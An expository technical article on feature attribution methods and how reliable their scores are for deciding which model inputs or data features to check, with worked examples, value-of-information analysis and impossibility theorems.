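# Reliability of feature attribution scores for choosing which inputs to check in deep learning

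## What attribution scores are and which choices they are used to make

A feature attribution score is a number that represents how much one part of a neural network's input contributed to one of the network's outputs. The part, called an input feature, may be a table column, a sensor reading, an image region or a word. A complete input, such as a patient record or a photograph, is called a case. Researchers developed the scores to explain single predictions to people, and engineers now also use them to decide what to check when they can't check everything.

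Engineers want help choosing which inputs to check when a model has too many to inspect by hand, as Meta's advertising models do. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes deployments with hundreds of models, thousands of features per model, and hundreds of data pipelines that produce those features in real time. Some models also take the outputs of other models as inputs. If a pipeline breaks, a corrupted feature can raise a prediction and cause the system to show an item that few people want. The model then continues training on data that reflects their lack of interest. When predicted engagement differs from observed engagement, Meta's procedure ranks the features by how much their attribution scores have changed since an earlier period, and an engineer investigates the highest-ranked ones (the first 30 in the published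 evaluation). The k highest-ranked inputs, taken as the ones to check, are called a top-k list.

### Features to check and cases to check

The engineer at Meta is choosing features, whereas a hospital that can pay a radiologist to reread only 50 scans out of a thousand has to choose cases. The literature conflates these two problems, partly because "input" can mean either a single feature or the complete case. In software testing, "test input prioritization" nearly always means ranking whole cases so that the ones a network is likely to get wrong come first. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) lists the usual signals: the network's confidence, its uncertainty, how unusual the case is for the network, and the distance from the case to the nearest training examples. None of them requires an attribution score. Many ranking methods exist, and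 *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares its own with 22 others.

A few methods turn attribution scores for the parts of an input into one score for the whole input. ThirdEye, a failure predictor for lane-keeping cars that *XMutant* (2025) uses in its experiments, starts from heatmaps, which show attribution scores for the pixels of an image. It condenses each heatmap into one confidence score, on the assumption that uncommon heatmaps go with unexpected driving conditions. This score helps identify moments of driving to worry about.

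One kind of check, the data quality check, tests whether the values reaching a model are correct. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, reports that teams run these checks on raw source tables, on the processed tables that feed the model, and on the final list of values at prediction time. One participant had found that a feature was arriving empty because an upstream system had stopped sending it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in feature attribution, alongside data quality, among the things that teams monitor. The evidence for monitoring in general is thin. Of the 78 sources in that review that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

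In a perturbation test, the tester deliberately alters a case and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. *XMutant* uses attribution scores to pick where in the case to make the alteration. Human validation effort is the time people spend reading cases or correcting records. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a literature review, describes two systems that direct this effort differently. One compares table entries with Wikipedia and sends the conflicts to a person, so it selects records that are probably wrong. The other selects the records whose correction would most change the model's performance, whether or not they look suspicious.

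### How the main methods compute a score

A case $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ features, and $f(x)$ is the output under study, which in a classifier is usually the score of one class. Most methods also need a reference value $x_i'$, often called the baseline, to represent the absence of feature $i$. The attribution score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$.

The most direct method replaces one feature by its reference value, runs the model again and records the difference:

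$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_d)$$

On images, the same operation covers a patch of pixels and is called occlusion. It requires one extra run of the model per feature or patch. Meta's system uses a variant that takes the logarithm of the ratio of predicted probabilities instead of their difference.

The gradient is much cheaper, because a single backward pass through the network yields it for every feature at once:

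$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. It measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution, the share of the output that a feature accounts for. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, note that the literature uses "sensitivity" and "contribution" as synonyms, along with "relevance", "importance" and "saliency". The difference still matters when choosing which inputs to check. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, illustrate it with handwritten digits. A gradient heatmap marks the pixels that, if changed, would make a digit look more or less like its class, and these may not be the pixels that put it in that class.

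A one-feature network makes the point starker. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though the move from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual case:

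$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $s_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point $(1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. Slopes accumulated along a path add up to the total rise, so the scores have a property called completeness:

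$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness lets an engineer read each score as a share of a known total. The scores of a case add up to the output minus the reference output, which can also be found by running the model twice. With a fixed reference, choosing cases by their total score is therefore the same as choosing them by output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $d$ features. Then

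$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

which is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula, with $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values combine completeness with two further properties. A missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every combination. The price is computation. An exact answer needs all $2^d$ combinations, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software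 samples combinations and estimates.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model $g$ to the network's behaviour around one case. It makes many altered copies of the case with some parts switched off, runs the network on each, and solves

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \left( f(x_z) - g(z) \right)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ records which parts are on, $x_z$ is the altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated models. Usually $g$ is linear, and its coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that one weighting, without the penalty, makes this regression return Shapley values exactly. LIME's original weighting was heuristic, and the resulting scores need not be complete.

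Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it, and its name for an attribution score is "relevance". Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, the rule known as LRP-ε is

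$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{l} a_l w_{lk}}\, R_k$$

where the sum in the denominator includes the neuron's bias, a constant it adds whatever the input. The small number ε stabilizes the division. The rule aims at conservation: the relevances in every layer, down to the input features, should total $f(x)$. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that this holds only approximately, because biases and ε absorb a part. Take a neuron with relevance 8 that received 2 and 4 from two neurons below and 2 from its bias. With ε near zero it hands down 2 and 4, and the remaining 2 never reaches the input.

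Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard older design for images, and scores regions where the other methods score pixels. The last convolutional layer holds a set of grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ positions, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

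$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Software then stretches this coarse map to the size of the image. The values do not divide the output among the pixels, so completeness fails here too.

### A function small enough to work by hand

Sarpong and Commey use the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ to show that two sets of scores can differ without either containing a mistake. For the input $(1, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the reference $(1, 0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because the first feature has the same value in the input and the reference, so only the second changes.

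The case $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, separates the methods as well. Take $(1, 1)$ as the reference, with output 1, so that there is a difference of 5 to account for. The gradient is $x_2 = 3$ for the first feature and $x_1 = 2$ for the second. Replacement gives $6 - 1 \cdot 3 = 3$ and $6 - 2 \cdot 1 = 4$. For Integrated Gradients the straight line is $(1 + \alpha,\, 1 + 2\alpha)$, and the scores are

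$$\phi_1 = (2-1)\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = (3-1)\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 3$$

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to 5, and the replacement scores add up to 7. Raising the first feature alone increases the output by 1, raising the second alone increases it by 2, and raising both adds another 2 units. Replacement counts those 2 extra units once for each feature, whereas Integrated Gradients splits them between the features. An engineer with time to check only one feature would choose the first if using the gradient's ranking, and the second if using either of the other two rankings.

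| Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ at the case (2, 3) | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 1) | Reference (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Replacement | 6, 6 | 3, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |

### Five choices inside a score

Sarpong and Commey trace differences like these to five choices that users rarely see: how a method represents absence, the reference value, the path, the perturbation distribution and the propagation rule. Not every method involves all five. They offer a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, and sensibly conclude that when two methods disagree under different settings, the disagreement reflects the settings and is not evidence about the model.

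How a method represents absence matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and the second column of the data is an exact copy of the first. Both columns average zero, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. If "absent" means that the feature is replaced with a value drawn independently from the data, the Shapley values are 1 and 0. If it means that the feature is unknown and the model's output is averaged over the values the remaining columns imply, they are ½ and ½, because the copy determines the original's value. Independent replacement gives the useful scores for finding corrupted data, because only a fault in the first column can change this model's output. Specialists disagree about which definition to use in general. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, and Aas, Jullum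 and Løland, who object that it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur.

The choice of reference value can hide a broken feature. Meta uses each feature's default, the value that replaces missing data during training, which keeps the altered cases within the range the model has learned from. But when a feature fails to arrive, its value already equals the reference, so it scores exactly zero and would be missing from a list of the highest scores. Meta's procedure ranks features by how much their scores change over time, which can reveal the fall to zero.

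Integrated Gradients scores depend on the choice of a straight-line path from the reference to the input, which is a defensible convention. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the case $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line, so it gets the full credit of 1. Shapley values, which in effect average over paths that change one feature at a time, assign ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this example, conceded that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective, but claimed that their method is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to characterize the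 method uniquely.

In LIME the corresponding choice is the perturbation distribution, meaning which altered copies the software generates and how much weight each one gets. LIME removes words from text, and in images it replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels, so a patch that resembles its surroundings hardly changes. Samek and colleagues add that the scores may depend on the sample of copies. In LRP the choice is the rule for passing relevance back through the layers. Samek and colleagues use LRP-ε in the upper, fully connected layers of an image network. In the convolutional layers they use a different rule, under which a neuron passes no relevance to inputs that weakened its activation.

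### Single cases, whole datasets and training examples

The scores discussed so far are local, meaning that each belongs to one output for one case. Global importance summarizes a feature over many cases and can be calculated in more than one way. Vishnampet and colleagues multiply the median size of a feature's nonzero local scores by the fraction of cases in which the score is not zero. This requires no labels, which suits a system where the true outcome arrives minutes or hours after the prediction. But with about 1,000 features and 10,000 cases from each of two periods, the model has to run some 20 million times.

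*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that measures global importance without local scores. The system shuffles a feature's values between cases, or blanks the feature out, and records how much the model's accuracy on labelled data changes. Pinterest has hundreds of models, each with tens to thousands of features, and the system repeats the measurement daily to find features the company could remove. The engineers rejected Shapley-based methods because sampling combinations of thousands of features every day would take too much computation.

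A feature can matter a great deal in a few cases and still have low global importance. By the formula used at Meta, a feature with a typical score of 2 in one case out of a hundred has a global importance of 0.02. A feature with a score of 0.1 in every case has a global importance of 0.1, so it ranks higher. That ranking is reasonable for deciding which pipeline to watch, but it is the wrong order for checking one of the rare cases, where the first feature typically has the much higher score.

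Attribution can also credit things other than the features of the current case. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares three kinds of scores: those for input features, for training examples, and for internal components of the model such as neurons. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the difference between the first two with a small linear model. The correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, but the second feature is zero in all training examples except one, so whatever the model learned about $x_2$ came from that example. When a prediction depends on $x_2$, a feature score credits the second feature of the new case, and a training-example score credits that one training example. The paper's method combines the two and credits the second feature of that training example.

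## What makes an input worth checking

Checking an input feature pays off only when its value is wrong, the error would do harm, and the check exposes it. For feature $i$ of a case, let $p_i$ be the chance that its value is wrong, $H_i$ the harm such an error would do through the model, $q_i$ the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and $K_i$ the cost of the check. The expected gain from checking is

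$$p_i\, H_i\, q_i - K_i$$

A check is worth making if this is positive. When the budget covers only some of the worthwhile checks, a sensible order is by gain per unit of cost, $p_i H_i q_i / K_i$, which is the feature's checking priority. If harm grows in proportion to the error in the output, then up to a constant

$$H_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left| f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) \right| \,\right]$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the case with feature $i$ put right, and the average runs over the values that the truth might have if the recorded value is wrong.

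An attribution score depends on the model, the case and usually a reference value, so it can inform only $H_i$, and an impossibility theorem about attribution limits even that use. Engineers have to estimate $p_i$ from repair histories, second sources or past values, because a network's weights don't show how often a thermometer drifts. Meta's ranking by change in score is slightly more informative about $p_i$ than the scores themselves, because a sudden change can indicate a fault. $q_i$ depends on the check. For example, a range check catches a temperature of 400 degrees but misses one that is off by two.

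National statistical offices have long ranked survey records in nearly this way. They can't verify every answer, and Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, report that finding and treating errors can take up to 20% of production resources. Lawrence and McKenzie (2000), in *The general application of significance editing*, rank queries about the data by the estimated effect of resolving each one on the survey's results. Di Zio and Guarnera (2013), in *A Contamination Model for Selective Editing*, give a typical score for a survey that estimates a total:

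$$S_i = \frac{p_i\, w_i\, |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{T}$$

Here $p_i$ is the degree of suspicion about record $i$, $y_i$ the reported value, $\hat{y}_i$ a predicted value, $w_i$ the record's weight in the estimate, and $T$ a rough estimate of the total. They warn that a score without $p_i$ raises many false alarms. Their own method estimates the chance and the size of an error together. Unlike a top-k list, it gives an office a point at which to stop checking, which is when the expected error in the remaining records falls below a chosen limit.

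The "model" in a survey is a weighted sum, so the harm from an error is easy to calculate. The harm is $w_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$, whereas the record's contribution to the total is $w_i y_i$. A large company that reports its turnover accurately contributes a great deal to the total but doesn't need checking. The chance of error can be learned from past corrections. Barragán and colleagues estimated it for the "social class" variable in Spain's part of the European Health Interview Survey by training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

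### A worked example

Take a model with three features:

$$f(a, b, c) = 4a + b + 6 \max(0,\, c - 1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = 5$ and $c = 0.9$, the output is 9. With a reference value of 0 for every feature, replacement, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all assign contributions of 4, 5 and 0, because each feature acts separately. The gradient is 4, 1 and 0. It therefore ranks $a$ first, while the other three methods rank $b$ first, but all four rank $c$ last.

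Suppose $a$ has a 1% chance of being off by 0.1, $b$ has a 1% chance of being off by 0.5, and $c$ has a 5% chance of being recorded as 1 lower than its true value.

| Feature | Contribution | Gradient | Possible error | Chance of error | Change in output | Expected output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| $b$ | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | +1 | 5% | 5.4 | 0.27 |

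If all three checks work equally well, $c$ is the one to check unless its check costs more than 54 times as much as the check of $b$. The main reason is that the output starts to climb at $c = 1$, outside the range of 0 to 0.9 that the scores describe. If the true value of $c$ were 1 or less, the error would not affect the output. The higher chance of error in $c$ matters less. Even if that chance were 1%, the expected output error from $c$ would still be more than ten times that from $b$.

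If an engineer used the plausible correct value, 1.9, as the reference for $c$, the replacement method would give a score of $9 - 14.4 = -5.4$, whose size equals the harm. But choosing that reference requires knowing what kind of error to expect, and an engineer who knows that can run the model on the corrected case instead.

### Contribution, sensitivity and share of variance

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a contribution is in units of the output, while a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input. Its example is $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but the two terms are 0 and 1, so the features' ranking reverses. Multiplying a sensitivity by the size of the likely error estimates the harm, provided that the slope stays roughly constant over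 that distance. A contribution already includes the input's distance from a reference value, but a checker needs its distance from the true value.

Sensitivities and contributions can differ widely even in a small, accurate network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion and serve as a standard test case in weather science. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate sensitivities and contributions without the network and compare them with its attribution scores. With one variant of LRP excluded, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching quantity, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other.

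Engineers who build simulation models have a third notion of importance, the share of output variance. They treat each input as uncertain, draw many combinations of values and run the model on them. The first-order Sobol index of input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left( \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i] \right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the output. The numerator measures how much the average output moves as $X_i$ varies, with all the other inputs averaged out. It also equals the average drop in the variance of $Y$ on learning the true value of $X_i$. This makes the index suited to what sensitivity analysts call factor prioritization: if every input has a true but unknown value, and all are equally expensive to measure, which one should be measured first?

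In the worked example, with independent errors, $c$ has a Sobol index of 0.997, and $a$ and $b$ share the rest. Variance-based analysis succeeds here, unlike the attribution scores, because the analyst has to specify how wrong each input might be. This makes the choice of distribution critical. If the analyst uses the spread of each feature across all cases instead of its possible error, a feature that varies widely between patients will have a high index even if the hospital measures it perfectly.

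Variance also gives extra weight to large errors. An input with a 0.1% chance of causing an output error of 10 has an expected error of 0.01 and a variance of about 0.10. An input with a 5% chance of causing an output error of 1 has an expected error of 0.05 and a variance of about 0.05. Which input is more worth checking depends on whether harm grows in proportion to the error or to its square.

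### The value of information

An error in the output does harm only if somebody acts on that output. Suppose a hospital treats a patient when the output of the worked example exceeds 12, and the recorded values give 9. Correcting $a$ or $b$ could raise the output to 9.5 at most, which would leave the decision unchanged, but correcting $c$ could raise it to 14.4. If the threshold were 20, no combination of corrections would reach it, so none of the inputs would be worth checking.

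Decision analysts measure this directly. Let $u(D)$ be the benefit of decision $D$, which depends on the uncertain inputs. The expected value of learning $X_i$ exactly is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[ \max_D\, \mathbb{E}[u(D) \mid X_i] \right] - \max_D\, \mathbb{E}[u(D)]$$

The first term is the average benefit if the decision-maker learns $X_i$ before choosing, and the second is the benefit of the best choice made without knowing $X_i$. The product $p_i H_i$ is a simple version of $V_i$ when $H_i$ measures the loss from the wrong decision. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) recommends $V_i$ for deciding which uncertainties to reduce in reliability assessments, partly because it is easy to interpret.

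*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1983; first published in 1966) works through a company's bid for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest competing bid anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the competing bid would add 27/96. The competing bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because it lets the company control whether it wins. Howard also observed that no real investigation can be worth more than perfect knowledge.

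*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the input most worth investigating has no effect on the current output. An engineer chooses among three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million, and the more expensive ones can withstand larger loads. Once expected damage is included, the middle system is the best choice. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because the engineer would switch to it if it turned out to be strong enough. The predicted damage under the current plan doesn't depend on that strength, so an attribution of this output would give it a score of zero. The cost per unit of overload multiplies the entire predicted damage, and its standard deviation is a third of its mean. But learning it is worth only about €2,000, because it would almost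 never change the choice.

The same example shows why $q_i$ belongs in the formula. Knowing the highest future load would be worth €1.88 million, about four times as much as knowing the strength of the cheapest system, but no inspection can reveal that load. Engineers can learn its typical level by collecting more load measurements, whose value rises with their number towards a limit of €336,000.

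Straub and colleagues also show that when the decision is to estimate the output and the loss is squared error, $V_i$ divided by the value of knowing every input equals the variance-based Sobol index. With other losses, the index may be a poor guide to which inputs are worth checking.

### Four hard cases

A feature at or near its reference value receives little or no contribution, however much an error in it would change the output. Higgs and colleagues, for example, forecast the Lorenz system, which moves around two lobes. Near the point between the lobes, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can send the system into the other lobe. Both variables are close to zero there, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives them little credit where a measurement error would do the most damage, even though the plain gradient is largest there. When the reference is also the default for missing data, a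 feature having that value is a reason to raise $p_i$.

Saturation can make either the gradient or the contribution misleading. The one-feature network of Sundararajan and colleagues has a flat output beyond $x = 1$, so at a recorded value of $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 while the contribution is 1. If the true value is between 1 and 3, the error doesn't change the output, and the high contribution would prompt an unnecessary check. But the output is wrong by 1 if the true value is 0, and the zero gradient would give no reason to check. Choosing the better score therefore requires knowing the likely size of the error.

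Two faults may matter only in combination. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with both features recorded as 0, correcting either one to 1 leaves the output at 0, but correcting both raises it to 1. With a reference of $(0, 0)$, every method described so far gives both features a score of zero. The checking formula does too, if an engineer applies it to one feature at a time. The first-order Sobol index can also miss interactions. If the output is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, both inputs have an index of zero, and analysts use a "total-order" index to capture the interaction.

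The remedy is to calculate $p$, $H$, $q$ and $K$ for the pair as a single item. If each feature has a 1% chance of being wrong and the faults are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. If a fault in a shared pipeline can corrupt both, the chance may be as high as 1 in 100. Shared pipelines are therefore a good place to look for groups, since nobody can test every combination. Howard's bidding problem shows a mild form of the same effect, with learning both unknowns worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 from adding their separate values. Straub and colleagues note that a group can also be worth less than the sum of its parts, as when duplicate sensors provide the same information.

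Evidence that the model doesn't receive has no attribution score. For example, a network might recommend a drug dose from age, weight and blood pressure for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Attribution divides the output among the three recorded features, and because completeness guarantees that the shares add up, the scores give no sign that a feature is missing. Harm "through the model" is also zero, because the missing fact can't change the network's output. Checking the kidneys still has value of information, since a doctor who knew about the kidney failure would prescribe a different dose. Straub and colleagues handle such cases by treating the result of a possible test as an extra uncertain input and calculating its value in the usual way. This requires an estimate of how the result relates to the quantities that matter for the decision.

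### When the two orders agree

For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, an error of size $e_i$ in input $x_i$ changes the output by $|w_i| e_i$. If error rates, detection rates and checking costs are the same for all inputs, the inputs are worth checking in decreasing order of $|w_i| e_i$. Ranking them by gradient size, $|w_i|$, gives this order when all errors are equally large. Ranking them by contribution size, $|w_i| \cdot |x_i - x_i'|$, gives it when errors are proportional to the distance from the reference value $x_i'$, as when every error is the same percentage of its input and the reference is zero.

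Features $a$ and $b$ in the worked example meet the condition for contributions because each is equally likely to be off by 10% of its value, and the contributions correctly put $b$ first. If both could instead be off by 0.1, the output errors would be 0.4 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, and the gradient would order them correctly. Engineers often rescale features to a common spread before training, but this doesn't make their errors equal, because a precise instrument may measure a highly variable quantity.

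The model only needs to be roughly linear over the range of plausible errors. Linearity also matters when several features may fail together. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, for the methods it compares, the scores of every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

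If a feature stops arriving and the system substitutes its reference value, the replacement score is exactly the resulting change in output, even if the model is nonlinear. Engineers deciding which data feeds to protect against outages can therefore use the size of that score as $H_i$, though they still need to know how often each feed fails.

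## What a high or low score lets one conclude about the model

In general, a high score means that the model relies on the feature. The usual case for checking by score also assumes that an error in such a feature changes the output, and that features with low scores don't need checking. Neither assumption holds in general, and the model's reliance on high-scoring features isn't enough to establish either one.

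### What a nonzero score proves

A feature that the model ignores completely should score zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists this among the standard axioms for attribution methods, and replacement and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it. A nonzero score from either method therefore proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. Shapley values give the same guarantee if "absent" means independent replacement, but not if it means averaging over the values that the other columns imply. This averaging is why the copied column in the earlier example scored ½ even though the model never used it.

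The guarantee covers the model, not the world it describes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients for assigning importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model, typically by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose one channel records a temperature plus electrical interference, and a second records the interference alone. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the temperature exactly. The second channel alone carries no information about temperature, so its score would mislead a scientist looking for things that vary with temperature. But an error of 3 in that channel shifts the output by 3, so the score is right for an engineer deciding which channels to check.

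The bigger difficulty is the word "somewhere". Take a model with one feature, recorded as 5, and a reference value of 0. Any complete method must give this feature the score $f(5) - f(0)$. Here are four such models, each simple enough for a tiny ReLU network:

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(4)$ | $f(5)$ | $f(6)$ | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $50x - 50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
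| B: $\tfrac12 x - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: $-2x + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | 0 | −8 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| D: $-2x + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | 0 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the true value is within 1 of the recorded value, an error does no harm in A, even though the score is 200. In D, such an error can change the output by 8, even though the score is zero, like the score of feature $c$ in the worked example on checking priority. B and C have the same score, but an error of 1 does not change B's output and changes C's by 10.

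If each function has its own input, adding the four together makes a single model with four features. The scores stay at 200, 2, 2 and 0, while the harm from an error of 1 is 0, 0, 10 and 8. An engineer who used the scores to choose one feature to check would pick the first and gain nothing, because an error of 1 there does no harm.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

These models are contrived, but they illustrate a general result. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) proved that scores from a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves near a case. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The four-feature model above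 relied on this property.

The theorem treats reading a score as a hypothesis test. Fix a case, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$, and the alternative that it varies substantially. A user sees only the score $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$, where $h$ can be any rule at all. Specificity is the probability of correctly not rejecting, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

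$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Rejecting at random with probability $r$, regardless of the model, gives specificity $1 - r$ and sensitivity $r$. This reaches the bound, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better performance than random rejection.

Models B and C illustrate the proof. B is constant within a distance of 1 and C is not, but both have a score of 2, so the user must reject for both with the same probability, $h(2)$. Specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(2)$ and sensitivity at most $h(2)$, so their sum is at most 1. In the general proof, the model can have any shape near the case, such as flat, rising or falling, and still have the same score, because its shape farther away can be adjusted to produce that score.

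This construction works only if the class of models includes such piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does. Some of the reference values must also lie outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise changing the model outside it would not affect the score.

The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both are complete and linear. Some accounts misreport it as saying that no method can have both properties. The ranking theorem for correlated features in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is a different result.

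The argument applies to the direction of an effect as well as its existence. Direction matters in recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get a better decision. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would lower their predicted risk of default. Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing at the answer.

The sign of a score can mislead about the effect of changing an input. Let $f(x) = x^2$, with reference values spread evenly from −1 to 1, so that the average reference output is ⅓. At $x = 0.5$ the score is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac{1}{12}$. Lowering $x$ from 0.5 to 0 lowers the output, but the negative score suggests the opposite, because 0.5 is above the average reference value. The score compares the output at 0.5 with the average over the whole range of references, whereas an applicant deciding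 how to change $x$ needs to know how the output would change from its current value.

### Are trained networks this awkward?

One objection is that nobody deploys models built to defeat an attribution method. Training might favour smooth, well-behaved functions for which scores are a decent guide, and a worst-case theorem can't rule that out.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data. They repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy and compared each network's SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores with its actual behaviour. For recourse, they tested whether the scores showed if the output increased or decreased with a feature. For spurious cues, they tested whether the scores showed if the output varied with a feature or stayed flat. Their published examples include a table of wine measurements for recourse and the CIFAR-10 image collection for spurious cues. They report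 that the sensitivity and specificity of these tests were close to those of random guessing.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because if a network is flat in 90% of the features tested, a user who always answers "flat" is right 90% of the time. Such imbalances raised some tests above 50% accuracy, but those tests still did no better than guessing at the same rates.

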